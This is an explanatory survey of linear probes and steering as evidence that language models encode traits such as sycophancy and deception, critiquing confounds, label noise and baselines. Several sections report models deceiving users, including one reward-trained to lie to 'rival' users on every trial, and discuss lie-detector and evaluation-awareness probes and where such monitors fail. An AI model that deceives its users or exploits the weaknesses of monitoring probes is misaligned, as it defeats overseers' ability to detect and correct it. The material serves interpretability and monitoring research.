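# Linear probes and activation projections as evidence that a model encodes a behavioural trait

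## What it means to say a trait is a direction

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. To make each prediction, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer. Researchers who study these numbers often claim that a model "linearly represents" a behavioural trait, such as sycophancy, honesty or extraversion, or, more briefly, that the trait "is a direction". The phrase covers several claims of very different strength. If the strongest were true, one weighted sum per token would be enough to monitor the trait, and adding one vector would be enough to change it. The usual evidence bears mostly on the weakest claim.

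### Hidden states, directions and projections

A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), each hidden state has 3,584 coordinates. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, write this step as zⁱ⁺¹ = zⁱ + fⁱ(zⁱ), where zⁱ is the hidden state that enters layer i and fⁱ(zⁱ) is that layer's contribution. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 adds to it is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

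Suppose, for a simple example with three coordinates, that two sycophantic replies give the hidden states (3, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −1), and two candid replies give (0, −1, 4) and (−2, −3, 0). The sycophantic average is (2, 2, 2) and the candid average is (−1, −2, 2), so the mean difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). "Direction" here means a vector like this one, with length one.

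The projection of a hidden state onto this direction is their dot product. For the first reply, that is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 3.4. The other sycophantic reply scores 2.2, and the candid replies score −0.8 and −3.6. Each reply now has one number instead of three, and the sycophantic and candid scores do not overlap. The third coordinate varies more than either of the others but has no effect on the score.

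### A tendency of the model, or a property of the text

A behavioural trait is a tendency in what a model does across many prompts, which is different from a property of the text it reads. Hidden states carry plenty of information about both. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* derives 385 trait directions from fictional characters. If a villain and a hero land far apart along an honesty direction derived this way, the model can distinguish honest characters from dishonest ones, but this doesn't show whether the model itself is honest.

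In ordinary probing studies, it is hard to separate a model's own trait from a trait of the text it is reading. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) looked for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They treat high stakes as a property of the situation, so they read the hidden states of all the content tokens. For sycophancy they read only those of the assistant's reply. In one of their pairs, a geography professor asserts that Bishkek is in Germany; the sycophantic reply agrees and the candid one answers Kyrgyzstan. Both replies come from the dataset, so the model is reading a sycophantic answer, and its hidden states may or may not resemble those of a model about to give one.

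Comparing models is a cleaner way to measure a tendency. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) uses 24 copies of the base model Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. It defines a trait's direction as the shift from the base model's layer-31 hidden states to the fine-tuned model's, averaged over 50 neutral prompts. The prompts are unrelated to the traits, so the shift can only come from the model.

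Traits that are opposites in behaviour need not be opposites in the hidden states, which casts doubt on the picture of a trait as a line with "high" at one end and "low" at the other. Fine-tuning produced a common drift whatever the trait, and this drift made up about half of each direction's length. With the drift removed, such opposites, for example caring for humans and acquiring resources, pointed in opposite directions no more often than random pairs did (p = 0.68). The result comes from one layer of one base model, so it is weak evidence about other models.

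### The usual evidence

Papers that call a trait linear often present three kinds of evidence. The first is the accuracy or AUROC of a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is a scatter plot of the hidden states on their first two principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Computing these components doesn't use the labels; the researcher colours the points by label afterwards and looks for two clusters. The third is a pair of histograms showing each group's projections onto one direction, along with Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. In the toy example, the difference is 5 and the pooled standard deviation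 is about 1.5, so d is about 3.3, which would be very large in most of psychology.

*DPN-LE* (2026), a study of how to edit the personality of language models, presents plots of this kind for all of the Big Five personality traits. High-trait and low-trait samples form clearly separate clusters from layer 12 onward in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and from layer 14 onward in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and *DPN-LE* uses the plots to justify editing exactly those layers. However, a plot showing that the groups differ at a layer does not by itself show that the layer is the right place to intervene.

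Two further procedures, steering and ablation, change the model's hidden states while it runs instead of just reading them. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states, and ablation removes their component along a direction.

Critics have long objected that a probe can detect a property the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the model and the probe in two separate steps, and that the second step doesn't involve the model's original task. A good probe score therefore shows that hidden states correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses it. He cites an experiment in which a probe learned to predict a linguistic property that didn't help with the task the model was trained on.

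### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that a trait is a direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. It grew out of a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The term "linear representation hypothesis" has become common only recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

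In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since finding many linear features is little evidence that the rest are linear.

Neither form helps much in deciding whether sycophancy is a direction. The strong form would settle the question if it were true, but the weak form could be true with sycophancy as an exception. Lee and colleagues add that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature found not to be a line was not one of the "some". Smith, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that a system can follow a rule, such as how a knight moves in chess, without explicitly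 representing it. This is a particular reason for doubt about behavioural traits, since by the same reasoning a model could reliably flatter its users through many small habits, with no variable that stands for flattery.

The strong form already has counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that these models use them for problems such as adding days to a weekday. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* extends this finding by describing how Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents each number on several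 circles at once, which encode the number's remainder on division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. Goodfire's researchers changed the month in the answer by steering along all the circles together, but they had to use values many times larger than those that occur naturally.

A single projection cannot distinguish all the points on a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at the right-hand end of the horizontal axis. Projected onto that axis, Monday scores 1 and Thursday about −0.9, so a probe trained and tested only on Mondays and Thursdays can separate them perfectly. But Tuesday and Sunday both score about 0.62, so this projection does not distinguish them. Most trait datasets have only two groups, high and low, which is not enough to detect a circle.

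Whether the circles are "non-linear" depends partly on how the word is defined. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that his team's original definition had conflated the idea that a feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks the second idea is more fundamental, and circles can satisfy it. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. But the claim that a trait is *a direction* depends on the first idea, that a feature is one-dimensional.

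### Three senses of "linear", and one proof

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the best-known attempt to make the hypothesis precise. It distinguishes three senses of the hypothesis. In the subspace sense, the differences between matched pairs ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") all point the same way. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can detect the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

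Their proof that the senses belong together starts from the way a model picks its next word. At the last layer, every word y in the vocabulary has an output vector u(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h · u(y)), where h is the final hidden state. Take the logarithm of the ratio for two words and everything else cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

If all the female-minus-male differences share a direction, projecting h onto that direction measures how strongly the model favours the female word. The subspace sense therefore implies the measurement sense. For intervention, Park and colleagues look for a vector whose dot product with the gender difference is positive and whose dot product with the difference for every independently variable concept, such as capitalisation, is zero. Adding this vector to h must raise the probability of "queen" relative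 to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king". In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of the 27 concepts they tested had a shared direction. After "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

Even in this simple setting, the vector used to measure a trait differs from the vector used to intervene on it. Park and colleagues make the two match by replacing the ordinary dot product with one built from the covariance of the output vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a step like this is necessary. If the first coordinate of every hidden state is doubled, a steering vector must double its first entry to produce the same shift, while a probe must halve its first weight to give the same score. Steering vectors and probe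 weights are therefore different kinds of object, even though they have the same number of entries, and treating one as the other requires an extra assumption.

A bigger limit is that the equation above holds only for the last hidden state, the one that is combined with the output vectors. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against citing the proof as if it covered them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that, for a simplified model of language, training on next-token prediction favours linear structure, but the same restriction applies to their result.

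Trait studies mostly use layers before the last. One investigation in the survey, which covered sycophancy and truthfulness among other traits, found that probes and steering both worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Sycophancy also doesn't come in word pairs like "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues show that, even outside the last layer, adding α times a vector v to a hidden state raises its score along v by α times the squared length of v. But this follows from the arithmetic of the score, so it holds for any vector, including one that has no effect on the rest of the model.

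### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-formed question. A claim becomes testable once it specifies a model, a location in the model, a definition of the feature, a set of data to evaluate it on and an error that would count as failure. One of their examples is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes that tried to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. With the same model and board, redefining the feature as "my stone" against "your stone" raised accuracy to 99% at the fourth layer.

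The claim "sycophancy is linear in Llama" would have to be made more specific, for example as "in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear score at layer 14, averaged over the tokens of the reply, distinguishes agreement with a user's false factual claim from a truthful answer, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on professors' questions about cities and companies." This version is specific enough to be proved wrong. The survey also asks authors to say whether they mean that the model forms the representation or that later computation uses it.

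### Four claims

That last distinction is right but too coarse for judging work on traits, so it helps to separate four claims. A trait is *separable* if a linear score distinguishes the two groups on new examples of the same kind. The score is *trait-specific* if, even in new settings, it follows the trait rather than a confound (something else that differs between the groups). The direction is *controllable* if moving hidden states along it changes the trait. It is *used* if the model's ordinary behaviour depends on where its hidden states lie along the direction.

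Suppose a model apologises needlessly, saying sorry in 30 of every 100 replies where it has done nothing wrong. A researcher collects replies with and without the apology, takes the difference between their mean activations at a middle layer as the direction, and gets an AUROC of 0.98 on fresh replies from the same source. The trait is separable in this data, but nearly all the apologies were in replies to angry users. On new conversations where every user is polite, the AUROC falls to 0.5, because the direction was tracking the users' anger.

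Bhardwaj and colleagues found an example of this in π0.5, a robot-control model. A linear probe on its hidden states predicted how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). When they changed the instruction from the pear to the apple but kept the camera images the same, the prediction barely changed. The probe had learned to predict progress from the video, regardless of the instruction. They use "weak decodability" for accurate prediction and "strong decodability" for the sensitivity to instructions that was missing here. These terms correspond closely to "separable" and "trait-specific".

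Now suppose the researcher repairs the dataset, and the new direction tracks needless apology with both polite and angry users, in English and in Turkish. The score is now trait-specific, but adding the direction to the hidden states still leaves the rate at 30 in 100. This could happen if the direction encodes that an apology has already appeared in the reply, which would make it an excellent sign of the trait without being a cause. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that task progress is also readable but not steerable, though their evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. They retrained a probe at layer 10 until it responded to the instruction, but for steering they injected the layer-0 direction, which had failed the pear-and-apple test.

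Suppose instead that adding the direction at a high enough strength makes the model apologise in 95 replies out of 100. The direction is controllable. The researcher then ablates it in ordinary conversations, and the rate stays at 30 in 100. Adding the direction may have activated a mechanism for writing letters of apology that plays no part in the model's everyday habit. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the parts of the hidden state a probe weights most are not necessarily the parts the behaviour depends on. It analyses a probe for true and false statements using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the components that lined up best with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing a set chosen partly by how active each component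 was, which changed it in 17.6% of cases.

The four claims do not strictly build on one another. The researcher's first direction, which tracked angry users, might have steered the model very well, since a model that represents its user as furious will probably apologise more. The direction would then be controllable without being trait-specific, and anyone who saw only the steering result would have kept calling it the apology direction.

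## Choosing the examples and ruling out other differences

The apology direction was confounded because nearly all the apologetic replies in the data answered angry users. A mean difference includes every average difference between two groups of examples, and a linear probe uses whichever differences best separate them. If a confound coincides exactly with the label, no analysis of those examples can tell the two apart. The result therefore depends heavily on what the researcher decides before computing a direction or training a probe, including how to make the trait appear, where to get the labels, what to compare the trait with, and at which token to read the hidden state.

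### Asking for the trait

The easiest way to collect examples of sycophancy is to tell the model to flatter the user in half of the prompts and to be candid in the other half. The two groups then differ in both the trait and the instruction. A direction that tracks only whether the prompt asks for flattery will separate them perfectly, but it won't detect flattery in a model that flatters without being told to.

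*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors, which were probes on hidden states, on replies from models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The detectors separated deceptive replies from truthful ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 when an inserted instruction had asked for deception, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without such an instruction. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test replies from the smaller model were unprompted, so a single score for the whole test set would have hidden the detectors' weak performance on unprompted deception. Incorrect labels may explain part of the gap. In one unprompted case, the reply labelled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the detector gave both almost the same score.

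With an instructed trait, the researcher can label each example by the instruction or by what the model then did. The instruction is cheaper, but the two labels agree only as far as the model obeys. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out the rate of agreement for lying. Suppose half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, and the model lies at rate h in the honest half and rate d in the deceptive half. The labels agree on this fraction of the examples:

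½ × [(1 − h) + d]

In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to deceive. Labels based on the instructions therefore matched whether the model had lied in 78.5% of examples. When the prompt only hinted at deception, Gemma-2-9B lied 3.8% of the time, and the labels matched in only 52% of examples, barely better than chance.

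Perfect obedience is also a problem, because if the model lies exactly when told to, the data cannot show whether a probe has learned the instruction or the lie. Jayabahu trained probes on the instruction label and checked whether, among prompts that asked for deception, their scores picked out the cases where Gemma actually lied. Only two of five wordings of the instruction produced enough disobedient cases to test. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so with the second wording the lies nearly always scored lower than the honest answers.

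Labels from judged behaviour avoid this, but they depend on the judge. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, a second language model re-scored 1,200 replies that another model had judged. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.92 overall but only 0.69 for the trait they agreed on least. For a trait like that, a direction found from one judge's labels may partly reflect how that judge scores.

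### Training the trait in

A researcher can also fine-tune a model to have the trait and compare it with the original on the same neutral prompts. This keeps differences in wording out of the direction, but the direction may reflect the fine-tuning itself as well as the trait.

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is their cosine, the dot product of the two unit vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B described earlier, all 276 pairs of trait directions had positive cosines, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The shared drift is 52% of each direction's length, which alone would give two otherwise unrelated directions a cosine of about 0.27 (0.52 × 0.52). Because every cosine is positive, on any one trait direction all 23 of the other fine-tuned models score higher on average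 than the original. A histogram comparing the model fine-tuned for a trait with the original would therefore look convincing even if the trait had contributed nothing to the gap.

Behaviour also drifts during fine-tuning. The same study fine-tuned three newer models on data designed to elicit no particular trait. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, became somewhat more inclined to claim sentience and comply with harmful requests, and less caring towards the user. Averaged across all the trait-specific runs, its behaviour also drifted towards that of its base model, the version before assistant training (ρ = 0.88 across the 24 traits). A plausible explanation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the assistant training.

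A better comparison is with a model fine-tuned in the same way, for the same number of steps, on neutral data or on the opposite trait. Both models then share the drift that fine-tuning itself causes, so most of it should cancel. Subtracting the average of many trait directions also removes the drift, but this requires many fine-tuned models and also removes anything the traits themselves have in common.

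### Choosing what to compare it with

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show in *Correctness Is a Direction* how much the comparison group matters when nothing else changes. They used 50 multiple-choice science questions to compute one direction from "no answer" to "correct answer" and another from "wrong answer" to "correct answer". They answered new questions with each direction by picking the option with the highest projection. In Gemma-2-2B, picking by the direction computed against no answer gave the correct answer 27.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, compared with 66.5% for the direction computed against wrong answers.

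The comparison with no answer gave the worse direction, but also the more consistent one. Armstrong and colleagues divided the length of each mean difference by the spread of the individual differences around it. In the three smallest models, this ratio was 27–49 for the comparison with no answer and 8–10 for the comparison with wrong answers. Adding any answer shifts the hidden state in much the same way every time, and this shift swamped the part related to correctness. The equivalent mistake with sycophancy would be to compare flattering replies with curt ones, which would give a very stable direction that measured warmth.

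Matched pairs are the standard way to rule out other differences between the examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that tracks whether a prompt seems to come from a test. It uses 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a user's request and once as part of an evaluation, with style, length and topic matched. The paper argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features.

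Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, matched the pairs even more strictly and found that view too optimistic. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and put byte-identical task text inside all 36 combinations. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. The framings shared 27% of the variance in the directions, and nearly all the rest was specific to one wording or another.

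A direction can be almost perfectly reproducible and still mostly reflect the wording of two sentences. Adding framings helps with this, but adding tasks doesn't, because each new task repeats the same wording. Noël estimates that ranking models by such a score would take about nine framings, under a charitable assumption about how much the models differ. Current practice uses one, and the choice of framing can reverse the result. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Four models is very few for a correlation, but both signs also appeared in two other model families.

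### Before the reply or during it

A hidden state read during the reply contains information about the reply's wording. If sycophantic replies tend to open with "Great point", a direction can separate them from other replies by detecting that phrase. Reading the state during the reply is fine for a monitor that only has to flag sycophantic text, but it gives weaker evidence about the tendency that produced the text.

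Reading activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, excludes the text of the reply. The direction can still pick up the topic, format and instructions of the prompt. It can also pick up the next word, because the model uses the last token's hidden state to choose it. If every sycophantic reply begins with "Yes" and every candid one with "No", a probe at this position may have learned only which word comes next.

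Small shifts in token position can change the result completely. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found that a truth probe ranked the examples in exactly the wrong order at the last prompt token (AUROC 0.000) but worked two tokens earlier. Positions counted back from the end also don't transfer between models. Llama's chat format puts more tokens between the user's message and the reply than Gemma's does, so "third from the end" refers to different kinds of token in the two models. It is better to define the position by its role, such as "the last token of the user's message".

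Averaging over many tokens makes the exact position less important, but it adds choices that papers often don't report. Noël tried 12 implementations that all fitted one published description but differed in details such as which layers they included and whether they dropped whitespace tokens before averaging. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the final score, far more than the differences between models did.

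### When the source is the label

All these problems are worse if each group of examples comes from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) set out to demonstrate this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 represented deduction, ARC-Challenge represented induction, and αNLI, in which the model picks the more likely explanation for two observations, represented abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a two-dimensional plot showed three clearly separated clusters.

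They then tried to remove the effect of format. They fitted a regression to predict each hidden state from the task's benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's reply, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what was left scored about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the whole separation.

This conclusion doesn't follow. Each of the three benchmarks had its own reasoning label, so every LogiQA task was labelled "deductive" and no other task was. A regression that predicts a hidden state from its benchmark predicts the benchmark's average, so subtracting the prediction leaves all three benchmarks, and therefore all three reasoning types, with the same average. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions a little, so the averages end up nearly equal.) When groups have equal averages,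 the best-fitting logistic regression gives every coordinate a weight of zero and can only guess.

Suppose Qwen3-14B had a coordinate that was 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise. It would equal 1 on all 250 LogiQA tasks and 0 on the other 500, so subtracting each benchmark's average would set it to 0 everywhere. Accuracy would fall to chance, as it did in the experiment. The test had to give this result whether the probe had found format, reasoning or both. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that removing the source may remove real signal, and they leave a milder test, which would remove only option count and reply length, for future work.

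Their other checks on format don't establish what the probe detects. A probe that predicted the benchmark also reached 100%, but its labels were the same as the original probe's with different names. A classifier that saw only the number of options scored 33.3%, which they describe as evidence that option count partly separates the types, but guessing would give the same score. Only αNLI tasks have two options, so a classifier that used option count properly would identify all of them and guess between the other two types, scoring about 67%. The most informative check kept only the two benchmarks with four options, and accuracy stayed near 100%. This rules out option count as the whole explanation, but the probe could still be detecting vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning.

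Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The reasoning matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance, which suggests that the model reasons similarly on all three benchmarks. They caution that the hand-written descriptions may miss subtle differences.

Finally, they steered the model from one type of reasoning towards another on at most 15 tasks it had previously got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, against an average of 31.7% with 20 random directions of equal strength. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the tested direction, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With 15 tasks, 40% is six correct answers and 31.7% is fewer than five, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It gives no good reason to think the direction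 controls reasoning, but it is too small to rule this out.

The study establishes that these 750 tasks cannot be used to tell whether the model represents types of reasoning or benchmarks, so the 100% result should be rejected as evidence that it represents types of reasoning. Deciding between the two explanations would require deductive and inductive tasks written in the same format and drawn from the same source, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

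### When truth and compliance coincide

Jayabahu's main experiment has the same kind of overlap, but Jayabahu then collects the examples that break it. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial, so no letter consistently stands for 1.

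On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained only on these trials gets the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a compliance probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial. The probe trained on ally trials then scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. That is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, so the hidden states clearly still encoded the truth. A probe trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. Someone who trusted the name "truth probe" might wrongly conclude from the first score that learning to deceive had removed this information.

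In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed and ally-only probe directions at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. The mixed probe was therefore not just the ally-only probe with its sign flipped, which would have given a cosine of −1. The ally-only probe also did not always fail. It scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth in two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. A probe trained on ambiguous labels can therefore either succeed or fail on new cases.

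The repair has some limits. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not test probes with equal numbers. The repair also needed rival trials labelled with the truth, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying won't have. And since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. One variant provides some evidence against simple copying. In it, an instructed model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, and the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4.

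Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each wording, using only ally trials. On rival trials, these probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a reference wording and left unchanged stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The wide spread came mostly from retraining the probe, although it looked like a change in what the model represented. Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed this. For one wording, the new and unchanged probes were both 100% accurate on fresh ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

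The mixed direction corrected the readout but did not steer the model better than the ally-only direction. Jayabahu steered an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B at layer 32 with each direction, at strengths from about −0.7 to +0.7 times the typical length of a hidden state. Across that range, in the 504 rival trials where the true bit was 1, the ally-only direction raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432, and the mixed direction only from 185 to 264. On the reward-trained model that always lied, the mixed direction never produced more than 2 truthful answers in 1,000.

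So the direction that measured truth better changed the answers less. This doesn't show that the ally-only direction is the model's real truth variable, because the same push on every trial could make the answer "1" more likely, which looks like honesty whenever the true bit is 1. On trials where the true bit was 0, neither direction made a single answer truthful over that range of strengths.

### Crossing the trait with the confound

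The general remedy is to include examples in which either the trait or the suspected confound is present without the other. Sycophantic agreement requires a false claim from the user and a reply that agrees with it. If the comparison group contains only replies that disagree with false claims, the direction may represent agreement in general. If it contains only replies that agree with true claims, the direction may represent the user being wrong. Including both kinds of reply in the comparison group prevents either feature from matching the labels by itself.

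However, the sum of the two features still separates sycophantic replies, which have both and score 2, from all other replies, which score at most 1. Crossing the trait with one confound therefore rules out that confound as the whole explanation, but not a combination of features. Jayabahu's game is stricter because the true bit depends on whether the prescribed answer and the user's role match, and no weighted sum of those two features can express that.

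*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an example using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier studies trained probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat and took their success as a sign that models recognise tests. Devbunova added the two missing combinations of source and format: chat requests rewritten by another model as benchmark-style questions, and conversational text from a benchmark. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that a probe at layer 24 classified as "evaluation".

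| Prompts | Trained on benchmark v chat only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational text from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the format almost perfectly. The probe didn't rely on length, which Devbunova had matched, or on formality, since it still classified nearly all chat requests as ordinary use when they were rewritten in an academic tone. The 94.5% figure somewhat overstates its failure, because a person shown a chat request written as a multiple-choice question might also guess that it came from a test.

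The success of the repaired probe needs more caution because a prompt's source still coincided with its label, though less obviously than in the reasoning study. The conversational "evaluation" prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark, while every "ordinary use" prompt, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats. An opening line by itself gives hardly any sign of a test, so a probe that labels all the MuTual lines "evaluation" has probably learned what MuTual looks like. Devbunova describes these lines as a proxy and does not claim to have found a true evaluation direction.

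Testing the probe on a format not used in training would be more convincing than testing it on new examples of the same four kinds. Jayabahu did this for instructions to lie, training on four wordings and testing on a fifth. At layers 24 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was at least 0.974 whichever wording was left out. At layer 8, it was at least 0.969 for four of the wordings but 0.404 for the other, which had been written without pairs of opposites such as "truth" and "falsehood". This suggests that the early-layer probe was detecting vocabulary. The average over the five wordings would still have been fairly high, which would have hidden this failure.

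### Keeping the reply identical

Researchers can also keep differences in the wording of replies from affecting a direction by using the same reply in both groups. In studies of deception, they prompt the model to be honest in one group and to lie in the other, then insert the same factual statement as its reply in both. Any difference in the hidden states over the reply must then come from the prompt.

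The drawback is that the prompt is now the only difference a probe can detect. Jayabahu tried the method with inserted replies that didn't mention the secret bit, so none of them was a lie. The probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.989, or between 0.66 and 0.95 when tested on both new trials and new wordings of the instruction. By the usual standard, it would have passed as a good lie detector.

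Using the same reply in both groups is more useful if the context determines whether the reply has the trait. For example, "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic after a false claim and candid after a true one. This removes agreement as a confound, but the groups still differ in whether the claim is true, so the disagreeing replies are still needed.

### Baselines that never see the hidden states

A baseline can expose a confound that nobody thought of. The usual one is a classifier that predicts the label from the word counts of each text, giving less weight to words that appear in many texts. If it does about as well as the probe, the examples are too easy to support a claim about what the model represents. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures success as the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. Its baselines also include simple features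 of the question, such as its length, its subject and the number of capitalised words.

For sycophancy, an activation probe can do only slightly better than word counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word counts from the replies alone gave AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets of replies from Gemma-3-12B, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B they gave 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that the activations contain some structure that the text does not. But the word counts covered only the reply, while the hidden states also reflect the question, which may explain the probe's small advantage. A model also computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain anything that a good enough reader of the whole text couldn't work out. A margin over word counts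 therefore shows only that the probe found something that word counts miss.

A strong text-based baseline doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, either. Sycophancy consists mostly of words, so they should give some clue to it. Only examples where the words are misleading can distinguish a probe that relies on words from one that detects something more. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such examples to test probes that predict what capabilities a query calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were 79% accurate, against about 62% for three text-based baselines, one of which used sentence embeddings rather than word counts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that its probes, trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets, clearly outperformed word counts. Both results are much better evidence than high accuracy with no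 baseline.

Researchers should also run a baseline on the test set. Noël found that word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a standard set of 400 prompts for measuring whether models recognise evaluations. Words such as "choice" indicated test prompts, while words such as "write" indicated ordinary ones. Noël also built meaningless directions by taking the pairs of examples used for a published direction and randomly swapping the examples within each pair. Averaged over many swaps, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The scores measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, so a direction could score well by separating the prompts in either order at any of many layers.

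To show that hidden states reveal something the model's output doesn't, a study has to use the output as its baseline. Armstrong and colleagues compared their correctness direction with the probability the model assigned to each answer. The direction predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability. The direction adds something, though 0.693 is a modest score.

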